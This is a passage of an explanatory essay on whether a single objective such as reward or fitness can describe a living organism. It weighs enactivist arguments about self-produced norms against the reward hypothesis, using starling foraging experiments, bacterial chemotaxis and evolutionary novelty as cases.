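# Can a Single Objective Describe a Living Organism? Enactivism, Bodily Needs and the Evidence

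## What it means for one objective to describe an organism

Economists, behavioural biologists and computer scientists often describe an agent as something that maximises one quantity, called utility, fitness or reward depending on the field. Enactivists, a school of philosophers and cognitive scientists, hold that no quantity fixed in advance can describe a living organism, because a living body makes and changes its own standards of success. Others reply that the body's needs for food, water, warmth and salt already supply a quantity rich enough to do so. Part of this disagreement concerns facts about animals, and a good part concerns what people mean by "describe".

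A European starling in winter has to eat, drink, keep warm and avoid hawks, and it cannot do all of these at once. Its fat reserves show the conflict. Bateson and Nolan (2022) explain in *A Refined Method for Studying Foraging Behaviour and Body Mass* that a bird with too little fat risks starving, while one with too much is at greater risk from predators. They kept twelve wild-caught starlings in two aviaries, with feeders that identified and weighed each bird when it pecked for food. Over 11 days, the birds gained about 6 grams each day, quickly at first and then more slowly, and lost the same amount each night. Could a single number sum up what such a bird is doing?

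A single objective could describe a starling if all the bird's needs affect one outcome, such as whether it survives the night. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more hour of feeding cuts its chance of starving overnight from 3% to 1% but raises its chance of being killed by a hawk from 1% to 2%. Its total chance of dying before morning falls from about 4% to about 3%, so the hour is worth the danger. If a further hour cuts starvation only from 1% to 0.5% and raises predation from 2% to 3%, the total rises to about 3.5% and the bird does better to hide. Thirst and cold can be added to the total in the same way, as other causes of death. Having many needs therefore does not by itself rule out a single objective. It is harder to say what determines how much each need counts against the others, and whether that weighting stays constant.

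### Objective, state, reward function and policy

An *objective* is a rule that gives each outcome or course of behaviour a single number. The aim is to make that number as large (or as small) as possible. In the example, the number is the chance of dying before morning, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

The *state* is the information a model includes about the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For the starling, it might include how many grams of fat the bird carries, the hour of the day and whether a hawk is in view. The modeller chooses what to include. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto allow anything from a raw sensation to a condition as subjective as being surprised or lost. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal.

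A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. "Feed if fat is below a certain level and no hawk is in view, otherwise hide" is a policy.

A *reward function* is an objective given step by step: a number for each state and action, summed over time. Write s for the state, a for the action and r for the reward function. Over n steps the agent then collects

r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ).

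Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the *expected* total, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a meal next week counts for less than a meal now. If the starling's reward is 1 for each day it is alive and 0 afterwards, with no discount, the expected total is the number of days it can expect to live, and the best policy maximises that number.

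Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. This is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a separate and bolder conjecture that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can arise from the pursuit of reward in a rich enough world. In their example, a squirrel whose behaviour maximises satiation has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff about them when thieves are watching, so one simple reward requires a whole set of abilities. They add that other rewards, such as survival time,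 freedom from pain or reproductive success, would probably produce similar abilities. If that is right, an observer who sees the squirrel perceive, plan and remember learns little about which of these quantities it maximises, or whether it maximises any.

### Three senses of "describe"

An objective describes an organism in the *behavioural sense* if maximising it would produce the organism's behaviour. For example, biologists who model fat storage as a trade-off between starving and falling prey predict that a bird should carry more fat when it cannot count on its next meal. This is called the insurance hypothesis. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) tested it on sixteen hand-reared starlings in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*. Over 32 days, they removed the birds' food for five hours on half of the days, at irregular times. For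 eight of the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green for the hour before each removal. The other eight saw the green bowl just as often, but at times unrelated to the removals. Both groups grew heavier over the experiment, and the birds without a usable warning weighed more, as the hypothesis predicts.

This result has some value as evidence because the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Without that, a behavioural fit is very easy to achieve. Silver and colleagues themselves point out that a reward can be chosen to encode any behaviour. If the starling receives 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, it is a perfect maximiser, but we have learned nothing about it. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, a blog post on the reward hypothesis, grants that a fitting function may exist for an individual, but adds that the function may change constantly, in which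 case any version an observer identifies is already out of date.

An objective describes an organism in the *mechanistic sense* if something inside the organism tracks the objective and uses it to guide what the organism does. In the starling, this would require a signal in the brain or blood that rose with the risk of starvation and drove the bird's response. The warned birds ate less during the green hour, and then lost less weight while the food was gone. Parker and colleagues had expected them to stock up, on the reasoning that uncertain food makes a bird hungrier, so it eats more and grows fatter. Their explanation is that these birds had learned to lower their metabolism before the fast, though the experiment recorded food, weight and activity and did not measure metabolism directly.

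*Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* shows a sharper mismatch. Across four experiments, starlings with unreliable food were about 3% heavier at dusk while eating about 13% less per day. Parker's birds did eat more as the weeks went by, so extra feeding may well contribute under some conditions. But in these four experiments, a modeller who inferred a stronger appetite from weight alone would have got the mechanism wrong. The insurance hypothesis can be right about how heavy a bird becomes while leaving open what the bird monitors and how it gains the weight.

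An objective describes an organism in the *normative sense* if it specifies what counts as going well or badly for that organism. Weight alone tells us little about this. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* reviews a 19-week experiment in which researchers removed starlings' food for a random five hours on five days of each week. These birds ended up about 2.7% heavier than birds with constant food, but they regrew less of their feathers and their telomeres shortened faster. Telomeres are the protective caps on chromosomes, and biologists often treat their shortening as a sign of wear. The extra fat looks like a success if judged as preparation for a lean day, but a loss if judged by the body's condition over a longer period. An objective that predicted the birds' weight exactly would not determine which judgment is right.

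Temperature regulation shows how a model can describe an organism's behaviour and mechanism without establishing a normative claim about it. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of bodily variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, within narrow limits, and a *set point* is the target value of such a variable. A simple model of a cold bird compares its body temperature with a set point and predicts shivering in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose the model predicts shivering perfectly and an anatomist finds a brain circuit that makes the same comparison. The model then describes the bird in both the behavioural and mechanistic senses, but it does not explain why cold is bad for the bird. An equation of the same form fits a wall thermostat, and no room temperature is bad for a thermostat. The normative claim requires a further fact about the bird, presumably that it dies if it gets too cold.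 Whether that fact is another objective or something of a different kind is a central question in the dispute.

Conversely, survival may be a good standard for how a starling is faring even if no part of the starling represents its chance of survival and it responds only to cold, hunger and the shape of a hawk. A starling that flies into a window has done badly by that standard, though its behaviour did not maximise its chance of survival.

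Set points are also limited in that a controller built around one responds only to how far the present value is from the target. A reinforcement learner instead evaluates a stretch of behaviour by what it led to, a contrast Rafiee and Sutton (2026) draw in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. A single fixed set point would describe a starling's body mass poorly, because the mass rises and falls by about 6 grams a day and settles higher when food is unreliable. A target that moved with the hour and the food supply would do better, but some further mechanism would have to move it.

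### Embodiment and enactivism

People in this debate often treat two claims about bodies as one. The first, *embodiment*, is the claim that the body shapes behaviour and thought. A starling's wings, beak and eye placement affect what it can notice, reach and escape. Similarly, Rafiee and Sutton note from work in robotics that changing a robot's physical form can change what it can perceive.

Someone who believes in a single objective can accept all of this. Silver and colleagues treat the agent as only the part that makes decisions, and the body, including wings and beak, as part of its environment. Sutton and Barto likewise place the computation of reward outside the agent, because the agent cannot alter it at will. They also warn that a whole animal is unlike a single agent, since it contains many such agents along with other components. In their terms, "the starling maximises reward" is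 therefore shorthand for a claim about some part of the starling. Embodiment makes that part's problem more complicated, but gives no reason to think the problem lacks an objective.

*Enactivism* adds that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining being brings forth what matters to it. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch first set out this view in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* illustrates the idea with sugar. Sucrose has its chemical properties whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, whose metabolism can use it. On this view, a creature's activity of keeping itself going gives rise to its needs, and with them the difference between good and bad surroundings. Enactivists call this self-production *autopoiesis* and the resulting relation to the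 world *sense-making*.

A mechanical starling with feathers, muscles and a beak could learn to fly by trial and error from a reward that an engineer wrote. Its body would shape everything it learned, so it would satisfy embodiment, but the standard by which it succeeded or failed would still come from the engineer. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for that evaluation arise from the agent itself. They conclude that reinforcement learning does well on self-evaluation, but that somebody outside the agent still defines the reward. This concession is notable because Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis. It does not contradict the hypothesis, though, because a goal can take the form of a reward function even if the agent did not produce the goal.

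Enactivism has three main strands. Original enactivism, which Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have developed since 1991, treats life and mind as continuous and holds that organisms generate their own norms by staying alive. Sensorimotor enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed, treats perceiving as something a creature does, using practical knowledge of how its sensations change as it moves. Radical enactivism, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed, denies that basic forms of cognition involve mental representations with content, and does not appeal to sense-making at that level either. The dispute over single objectives mainly concerns original enactivism, because that strand makes the strongest claim about where an organism's standards come from.

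Four positions on that quarrel have been worked out in detail:

- Original enactivists hold that a living thing produces and revises its own standards, so that no objective written down beforehand can capture what matters to it.
- Defenders of the reward hypothesis hold that some reward function will express any set of goals, provided that the preferences behind those goals are consistent in certain ways.
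- Proponents of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston formulated, hold that every self-organising system, living or not, works to minimise one quantity, roughly a measure of how unexpected its sensory states are.
- Proponents of homeostatic reinforcement learning hold that reward comes from the body itself, and that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body nearer to its set points.

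## The enactivist case: living things set their own standards

Original enactivists often argue from the example of a bacterium. It has no brain and nobody has trained it, yet sugar is good for it and poison is bad. If this difference comes from the bacterium's own activity, then a starling's hunger and cold may be a more complex case of the same thing.

### From self-production to sense-making

A bacterium's enzymes break down sugar, and the cell uses the energy and materials to make more enzymes and repair its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis* for this kind of organisation and set two conditions for it. The system's components must continually regenerate the network of processes that produced them. They must also mark that network off as a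 distinct unit in space, as a cell's membrane does. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and has to be built by someone else.

*Operational closure* is a more general property of a network in which every process depends on, and supports, at least one other process in the network. Such a network can still exchange material with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it takes in food and expels waste. Closure gives a way to decide what belongs to the organism. Sunlight powers a plant, for instance, but it is outside the network because the plant does nothing to sustain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less obvious case, in which some insects and spiders breathe underwater from air bubbles trapped in their abdominal hair. Since the animal depends on the bubble for air and also holds it in place, enactivists count the bubble as part of the network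 while the arrangement lasts.

*Precariousness* means that the processes of a self-maintaining network would run down without one another. A bacterium soon falls apart if its reactions stop, whereas a stone remains a stone if nothing happens to it. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, derived a norm from this fact, and the whole enactivist case depends on that step. They argue that, whatever a bacterium is doing, there is something it ought to be doing if it is to go on existing, and that this holds for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone is watching.

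Autopoiesis alone does not make a well-fed bacterium better off than a starving one, because both are still producing themselves. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, addressed this by adding *adaptivity*, an organism's capacity to detect and correct tendencies that would end in its death. An organism stays alive only within a range of conditions, called its *viability*. When an adaptive organism's state drifts towards the edge of that range, it responds differently than it would to a drift away from the edge, and reverses the drift before it dies. An adaptive organism can therefore do better or worse while it is still alive.

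Bacteria such as *E. coli* show this when they swim. A cell travels in short runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. If the sugar around it is increasing, it tumbles less often, so over time it drifts towards the sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues stress that the cell has no map of the gradient and no access to its own movement through space, only a single intensity that rises or falls. But a rise means more food, and the cell responds to it. Enactivists call this *sense-making*, which means relating to one's surroundings as good or bad for one's own continuation. The dangers Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind include imbalances that the organism counteracts long before they threaten its life.

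### What makes something an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues use these ideas to define agency by three conditions. An agent must be an *individual* that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It must also be the source of its activity (*interactional asymmetry*) and regulate that activity by its own norms (*normativity*).

Asymmetry is surprisingly hard to define. A gliding bird spends almost no energy, so energy use is a poor test. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it follow nearly the same path, so statistics about what influences what would hardly separate them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction. Write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions that shape how they affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are:

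dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment affect each other. In the third, which applies only for a limited time, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions. When the diver jumps, a few muscle movements take her from interacting with solid ground to free fall. For a bacterium, p could be how often it reverses its flagella, the rotating filaments that drive it through the water.

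Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Activity meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
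| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, because its receptors respond to the molecule whether or not the cell can use it. In a note to their definition, Barandiaran and colleagues exclude regulation by a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the organism. They regard such a part as an external constraint on the agent, like a thermostat installed in it. A bacterium that steered only by receptors with fixed settings would therefore not meet their definition. Whether a given bacterium is an agent depends partly on how far its metabolism influences its swimming, which has to be tested by experiment.

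### The argument against a single objective

Enactivists rarely set out their case against a single objective as a list of premises, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as its processes keep one another going. This is a factual claim about how organisms work. It is background to the mechanistic sense of "describe", and does not by itself rule out any objective.
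2. Because these processes can fail, some conditions are good and others bad for the organism itself. This bears on the normative sense.
3. The organism regulates itself as a whole, and no part of it steers by a fixed target that ignores the state of the rest. This bears on the mechanistic sense. If it is true, nobody will find the organism's objective stored in one of its parts.
4. The organism's standards change as its processes change, through growth, learning and new habits. This bears on the normative sense, and also on the behavioural sense if the new standards alter what the organism does.
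5. An objective fixed in advance cannot change along with them. This is a claim about objectives, so it bears on all three senses.

The conclusion is that no objective fixed in advance can describe a living organism.

The weakest part of the enactivist case is the claim that a fixed objective cannot accommodate changing standards. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, gives the example of a person who can get by on less water over the next five hours if the weather is cool and they drank enough in the last two. The standard for drinking therefore varies with circumstances. But a modeller can include the temperature and the person's recent drinking in the state, and the same reward function then gives a different result in each case. To answer this objection, enactivists need the stronger claim that organisms undergo historical change, in which the states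 possible for them change, so that nobody could have listed all the relevant states beforehand.

Barandiaran and colleagues consider it logically necessary that an agent's regulation does not come from a part with a fixed norm. But logic could show at most that such a part would not express the agent's own standards. Physiologists have to find out whether organisms contain such parts and how much of their behaviour those parts control.

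The case is stronger in the normative sense. If things can go well or badly for a bacterium because of how it keeps itself going, an outside observer does not choose what counts as success for it. But an observer could try to write that standard down as an objective, and survival is the natural candidate.

### Why "stay alive" is not simply the missing objective

Enactivists resist this suggestion for two reasons. First, being alive is all or nothing, so survival has no degrees for an organism to increase. Second, an organism stays viable by keeping within certain limits, while an objective seems to require maximizing something. For example, a bacterium that is warm enough doesn't need to find the best possible temperature.

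The second reason goes back to the beginnings of enactivism. In an extended abstract on value in enactive theory, Barrett describes the original framework as purely proscriptive, meaning that it ruled out what an organism could not survive and prescribed nothing else. A 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela then ascribed purposes to living things. Barrett argues that this paper made it unclear whether enactivists still accept the original restriction, and that later work on adaptivity and agency has not resolved this. An organism with purposes seems to aim at something, not just avoid death.

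Neither reason shows that survival isn't an objective. The starling's reward of 1 for each day alive works just as well for a bacterium if we count minutes instead of days, and it assigns a number to every possible life.

The all-or-nothing reward also produces a gradient. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bacterium has a 1% chance of dying in each minute it spends in sugar-poor water, and a 0.1% chance in sugar-rich water. If the risk in each place stays constant, the expected lifetime is 1 divided by the risk per minute, which gives 100 minutes in poor water and 1,000 in rich water. Each minute of life earns the same reward in both places, so the expected total is ten times higher in the rich water. If the risk falls as the sugar concentration rises, the expected total rises as the bacterium swims towards the sugar.

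An objective can also represent a boundary. Suppose there is no randomness and the bacterium can live for at most 1,000 minutes. Every policy that keeps it alive for the full time then scores exactly 1,000, whether the bacterium is well fed or close to starving. The objective is flat inside the boundary, with many equal maxima, and drops at the edge.

Enactivists can reply that this reward cannot guide the bacterium's behaviour. The bacterium receives 1 every minute while it lives, and the first 0 comes when it is too late to learn anything. It would need some other way to distinguish conditions that lead towards death from those that lead away from it, a capacity Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Natural selection can explain why bacteria have sugar receptors, because lineages without them died out. But then the receptors and the metabolism guide the behaviour, and the survival objective summarises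 their effect. This reply seems right, so survival might describe a bacterium in the behavioural sense but not in the mechanistic sense.

Enactivists can also reply that "alive" means something different for each organism. Oxygen sustains some bacteria and kills others, so whoever writes the reward function must first find out what keeps that particular organism alive. On this view, the objective describes a standard that the organism's organisation has already set. This is a fair point about where the standard comes from, but the objective can still describe it accurately. Division is a harder problem, because when one bacterium becomes two, somebody has to decide whether the reward continues for one daughter, both or neither, and the instruction to stay alive does not settle this.

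Finally, enactivists deny that survival is the only thing that matters to an organism.

### Habits and skills as a second source of standards

Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the interdependent processes could be the chemical reactions of metabolism, but also patterns of brain activity, loops of movement and sensation, or social habits. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran developed this idea in their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life*. They argue that the habits and skills of an animal with a nervous system can form a self-sustaining network with its own conditions of viability.

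Even a single habit sustains itself to some degree. Barandiaran and Rama compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. When someone smokes after meals, each cigarette strengthens the association between meals and smoking, and the ashtray on the table makes the next one easier to light. Repetition sustains the habit even though smoking may shorten the person's life.

That does not yet make smoking a source of standards for the smoker. Barandiaran and Rama themselves say that a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject. Smoking also has an ordinary reward-based explanation, since nicotine acts on the brain's reward system. A model that assigns a high reward to nicotine can predict that someone will smoke even though it harms their health.

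On the enactivist account, standards appear when many habits come to depend on one another. For a potter who has worked at the wheel for thirty years, centring the clay depends on a way of sitting and a feel for how wet the clay is. Those skills depend on daily practice, which in turn depends on a workshop, tools and customers who want the pots. A shortcut that ruins the potter's touch is bad for this whole way of life even if it does no harm to the potter's body. Years of breathing clay dust can also scar the lungs while the craft flourishes. The standards of the craft then conflict with those of the body, and an objective that contained only survival would leave out the standards of the craft.

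To explain how such an agent can have a goal and fail to reach it, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The agent's own activity helps to form these attractors, and they dissolve once the agent has reached them. Many scientists also model goals as attractors, but Barandiaran and Rama object that if a goal were simply whatever state a system ends up in, no agent could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They compare their own account to a ball that rolls on an elastic sheet and changes the slopes ahead of it by its own weight. They add that the agent is not the ball, because an agent also shapes the sheet.

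On this account, goals are nested. In one example, someone who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass needs both the drink and the glass. The drink could come from the fridge, a shop or a café, so an empty fridge does not end the search. If every source fails, the person has to give up on ginger ale and find another way to achieve what the drink was for, such as quenching thirst or feeling at home at a party. An agent shows that it has a goal by persisting, switching to other means, or abandoning the attempt for the sake of something else.

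Barandiaran and Rama place the self-maintenance of the whole network of habits and skills at the top of the hierarchy and describe it as the system's ultimate goal. This concedes a lot, because it looks very much like a single objective. They can answer that its content is not fixed. A potter at sixty has a different network to maintain than she had at twenty, partly because of what she did in between.

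But "maintain whatever network you now have" is itself a fixed rule, though what satisfies it depends on the current state. To turn it into an objective, somebody would have to assign a number to how well a network is maintained, and say how much it can change before it counts as a different network. A potter who gives up pottery to become a nurse has perhaps lost one way of life and gained another, and the rule needs a way to score that change. Barandiaran and Rama do not provide one, since they set aside the precise mathematics of goals. Their account therefore leaves open whether such a score is possible.

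### What reinforcement learning has and lacks

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria are its own. The answers also differ between kinds of artificial system.

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, has neither feature in their view. Only comparison with the labels shows whether the program's output is right. They put large language models in the same group, arguing that these models learn to imitate human text and need an outside signal to evaluate their output. Developers now also train such models by reinforcement learning, so the description fits only part of their training. A classical planning program does a little better, because it can check whether it has reached a goal someone specified. A controller does better still, because it continually measures its distance from a target.

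Reinforcement learning does better than all of these because the agent also considers delayed effects. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as an important aspect of normativity, even though someone other than the agent still defines the reward.

Some researchers have tried to narrow this gap. In work on intrinsic motivation, an agent rewards itself for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Other programs form new goals from what they happen to have achieved. In active inference, which applies the free energy principle to behaviour, the agent acts to reduce expected surprise. Rafiee and Sutton count these as partial steps towards autonomy. But a designer still decided that learning progress or low surprise was worth pursuing, and the agent does not need either to keep existing.

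Barandiaran and Rama hold that an organism's norms come from how it works now. They say that the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body currently depend on its doing so, and the heart depends on them. Many philosophers instead define the heart's function by what hearts did in the past that led natural selection to favour them. One objection is that organisms did not choose their criteria either. A bacterium inherits its receptors, and its ancestors' deaths shaped them much as an engineer's decisions shape a reward function. Barandiaran and Rama would answer that this history is not the source of the bacterium's norms.

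On the enactivist account, a criterion belongs to an agent if the agent's continued existence depends on meeting it. A bacterium that stops obtaining energy disintegrates, whereas a chess program that loses every game continues to exist unless its programmers delete it. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest it could involve the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware or the skills it has learned.

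### An objection from autopoietic theory

The enactivist case depends on the claim that the organisation of living things justifies talk of purposes. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue against this claim from the theory of autopoiesis itself. Maturana, who invented that theory with Varela, described living things without any goals or norms, and Villalobos and Ward think this was the right conclusion to draw from closure.

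Their central point is that a closed loop is not directed at anything. Enactivists and Maturana agree that sensing and moving form a loop, in which what a bacterium senses depends on how it moves and vice versa. An observer can describe the loop as starting with either sensing or movement, but the loop itself has no beginning or end. Nothing in it makes the environment the part that the rest is aimed at. If an organism is directed towards its surroundings, something other than closure has to explain this.

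Villalobos and Ward argue that self-determination does not set living things apart from machines, because on Maturana's view every physical system responds to outside events in ways that its own structure determines. Pressing the button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the machine's structure determines what happens next.

The enactivist might point instead to selectivity, since sugar matters to the bacterium and other substances do not. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. Oxygen keeps it burning and nitrogen is irrelevant to it, yet nobody thinks it seeks or values oxygen. They allow that closure and selectivity together might be enough for something to have purposes, but say that enactivists need to explain why, when neither is enough alone.

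Enactivists have a good reply to part of this. Barandiaran and colleagues define an organism's boundary by mutual dependence among processes rather than by a loop of sensing and moving. The sugar in the water affects the bacterium, but its presence there does not depend on the bacterium. It therefore falls outside the network regardless of the observer's point of view, so the boundary between organism and environment is no longer arbitrary.

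The candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat, so these processes would run down without one another. If precariousness is enough for norms, as the argument of Barandiaran and colleagues suggests, then there is something a candle flame ought to do, which few enactivists would want to say. Their best answer is adaptivity. As the wax runs low the flame shrinks, but nothing in it detects the decline or moves it towards fresh fuel, whereas a bacterium in thinning sugar changes how often it tumbles. Villalobos and Ward expressly leave adaptivity and sense-making out of their review, so their argument does not apply to this answer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, enactivists in this tradition already hold that autopoiesis is at most a necessary condition for the kinds of cognition that involve a world.

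Adaptivity alone would not be enough either. A robot vacuum cleaner detects that its battery is low and returns to its charger, but if it fails to get there, it sits intact until somebody plugs it in. The enactivist therefore needs both precariousness, which means that the bacterium has something to lose, and adaptivity, which means that its behaviour depends on whether it is about to lose it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes the resulting difference by saying that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

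Someone who agrees with Maturana could accept every fact in this reply and still say that "lose" is an observer's word for one chemical change among others. Precariousness and adaptivity together separate bacteria from flames and vacuum cleaners in a principled way, but they do not prove that the difference amounts to a norm. If the difference is not a norm, the enactivist case fails at its second premise. Defenders of a single objective in the normative sense would then also need a new basis for their claim that warmth and food are good for a starling.

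## The argument that a life has no fixed set of possible states

The writer of a reward function must list in advance the states and actions it covers. If a starling enters a condition not on the list, the function assigns no number to that condition and cannot determine which course of action scores best. Several biologists and philosophers argue that living things keep entering such conditions, and would do so however long the list was.

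### Historical change

In physics, a system's *phase space* is the set of all states it could be in. A pendulum's phase space has two dimensions, angle and speed, and its motion traces a path through that space. A starling that gains 6 grams by dusk likewise moves between states already in its phase space. In *historical change*, by contrast, the set of possible states itself changes.

A fixed set of possible states can accommodate metamorphosis. A caterpillar has no wings, so none of its states includes a wingbeat rate, but a modeller who has watched earlier generations knows that it will become a butterfly and can include the butterfly's states from the start.

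An organ put to a new use is a harder case. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) trace the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover in the water, to the lungs of lungfish. On their account, water got into some lungs, and the ratio of air to water in the resulting sac came to control whether the fish floated or sank.

An objective written for these fish while the sac was still only a lung might have listed states such as the oxygen in the blood, the food in the gut and the distance to the surface. Once some fish could hover without swimming, two fish could match on all three measures even though only one had to work to stay in place, and the old objective would score them the same. A worm might then evolve to live only inside swim bladders, and nobody would have listed its possible states in advance either.

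Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer also cite historical change as an objection to the free energy principle, whose mathematics concerns systems in a steady state.

### No law for the course of evolution

The argument of Longo and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Physicists can state a system's phase space before anything happens, and laws then determine how the system moves through it.
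2. In evolution, the quantities that matter are the functions that natural selection acts on, such as pumping blood or hovering.
3. New functions keep appearing, and nobody can state beforehand what they will be.
4. Without a settled set of quantities, nobody can write equations for how those quantities change.
5. So no law determines the course of evolution.

The argument depends mainly on its third step. To support it, Longo and colleagues cite the swim bladder, jaw bones that became the bones of the middle ear, and bacterial flagella built from proteins that once did other jobs. They also ask whether we could name every new use that evolution might find for parts of the human body over the next three million years. They answer no, because we can't name all the environments people might face and would never know that the list was complete. They are surely right about the limits of what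 we can know, but this doesn't show that no complete list exists.

The argument requires that an organism's space of possible states gain new kinds of dimension, because physics can already deal with more dimensions of a familiar kind. When a gas gains a molecule, for example, its phase space gains six dimensions, three for position and three for momentum. Physicists can handle this because they know what kinds of particle might arrive and how probable each number of particles is.

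Longo and colleagues also argue that evolution cannot be maximising a single number, because that would require ranking all biological functions from worse to better, and an elephant's front legs are neither better nor worse than a kangaroo's. This is a reasonable objection to a single scale for all of life, but an objective for a particular kangaroo only has to rank the courses of action open to that kangaroo. Longo and colleagues grant that physical optimality can shape some organs, such as lungs and blood vessels, and that physics could explain how a heart works once hearts exist.

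A kangaroo does not evolve new organs during its lifetime, so showing that a single life has no fixed set of possible states requires a faster source of novelty than evolution. Longo and colleagues think their argument extends to an individual's growth, because dividing cells never produce exact copies, but they leave the details to other work.

### The uses of an object

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that behaviour is a faster source of new possibilities. They mainly argue against the idea that computer programs could match the general intelligence of animals, but their premises concern *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent with goals. For example, a screwdriver can be used to tighten screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off a window. They call the number of its uses *indefinite*,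 meaning that it may or may not be infinite, but nobody can know all the uses in advance.

They then argue that one use of an object cannot be deduced from another. An engine block can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who knows only that it holds down paper can infer that it is heavy, but not that it has hard, sharp corners. The uses also have no order that would lead from one to the next. In their view, a computer program can only deduce consequences from the kinds of things and properties its programmers supplied, so it can never find a use that depends on something the programmers left out. They conclude that no program could reproduce everything organisms do.

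The argument depends on the claim that nobody can deduce one use of an object from another. That is true, but a modeller can start from physical properties instead. Given the block's mass, shape and hardness and the strength of a coconut shell, an engineer could work out that the corner would crack the shell. Roli and colleagues accept that a program with the right properties and rules could find this use, but they deny that a list of those properties and rules is ever complete. They compare a program's world to Lego bricks, which combine in a vast number of predetermined ways, whereas a child with sticky tape and a cutter can make shapes that nobody defined. These shapes are still arrangements of plastic in space, so the example may only show that a list of whole bricks was too coarse.

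An objective can also ignore how objects are used. A rule that gives 1 for each opened coconut applies equally whether the coconut was opened with an engine block, a rock or a method nobody has thought of yet. Roli and colleagues object that a robot pushing the block around could not tell that it was getting closer to success, because the early steps are useful only in combination with later ones. This makes the objective hard to learn from, but the objective still scores the result.

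As evidence, Roli and colleagues point to simulations of evolution such as Avida, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. These digital organisms can switch to new food sources, but only ones the programmers made edible when they set up the simulation. They say such simulations always stop growing more complex at some point. That fits their argument, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds are too small.

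There is little published criticism of the 2022 paper. In a short LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one participant objects that learning programs need no list of uses and are known for reaching their goals in unpredictable ways. Roli and colleagues had already answered that designers still choose the variables a program receives and the quantity it learns to improve. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a fixed objective can produce behaviour nobody listed, so unlisted behaviour is weak evidence that an organism has no objective.

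### Deciding what is relevant

The most far-reaching version of the argument concerns what an organism must do before it has a problem to solve. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. For the paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while the porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness. Which properties of water matter therefore depends on the organism as well as the water. Since the world has indefinitely many properties, an organism has to pick out the few that matter to it before it can act sensibly. Jaeger and colleagues call this *relevance realization*.

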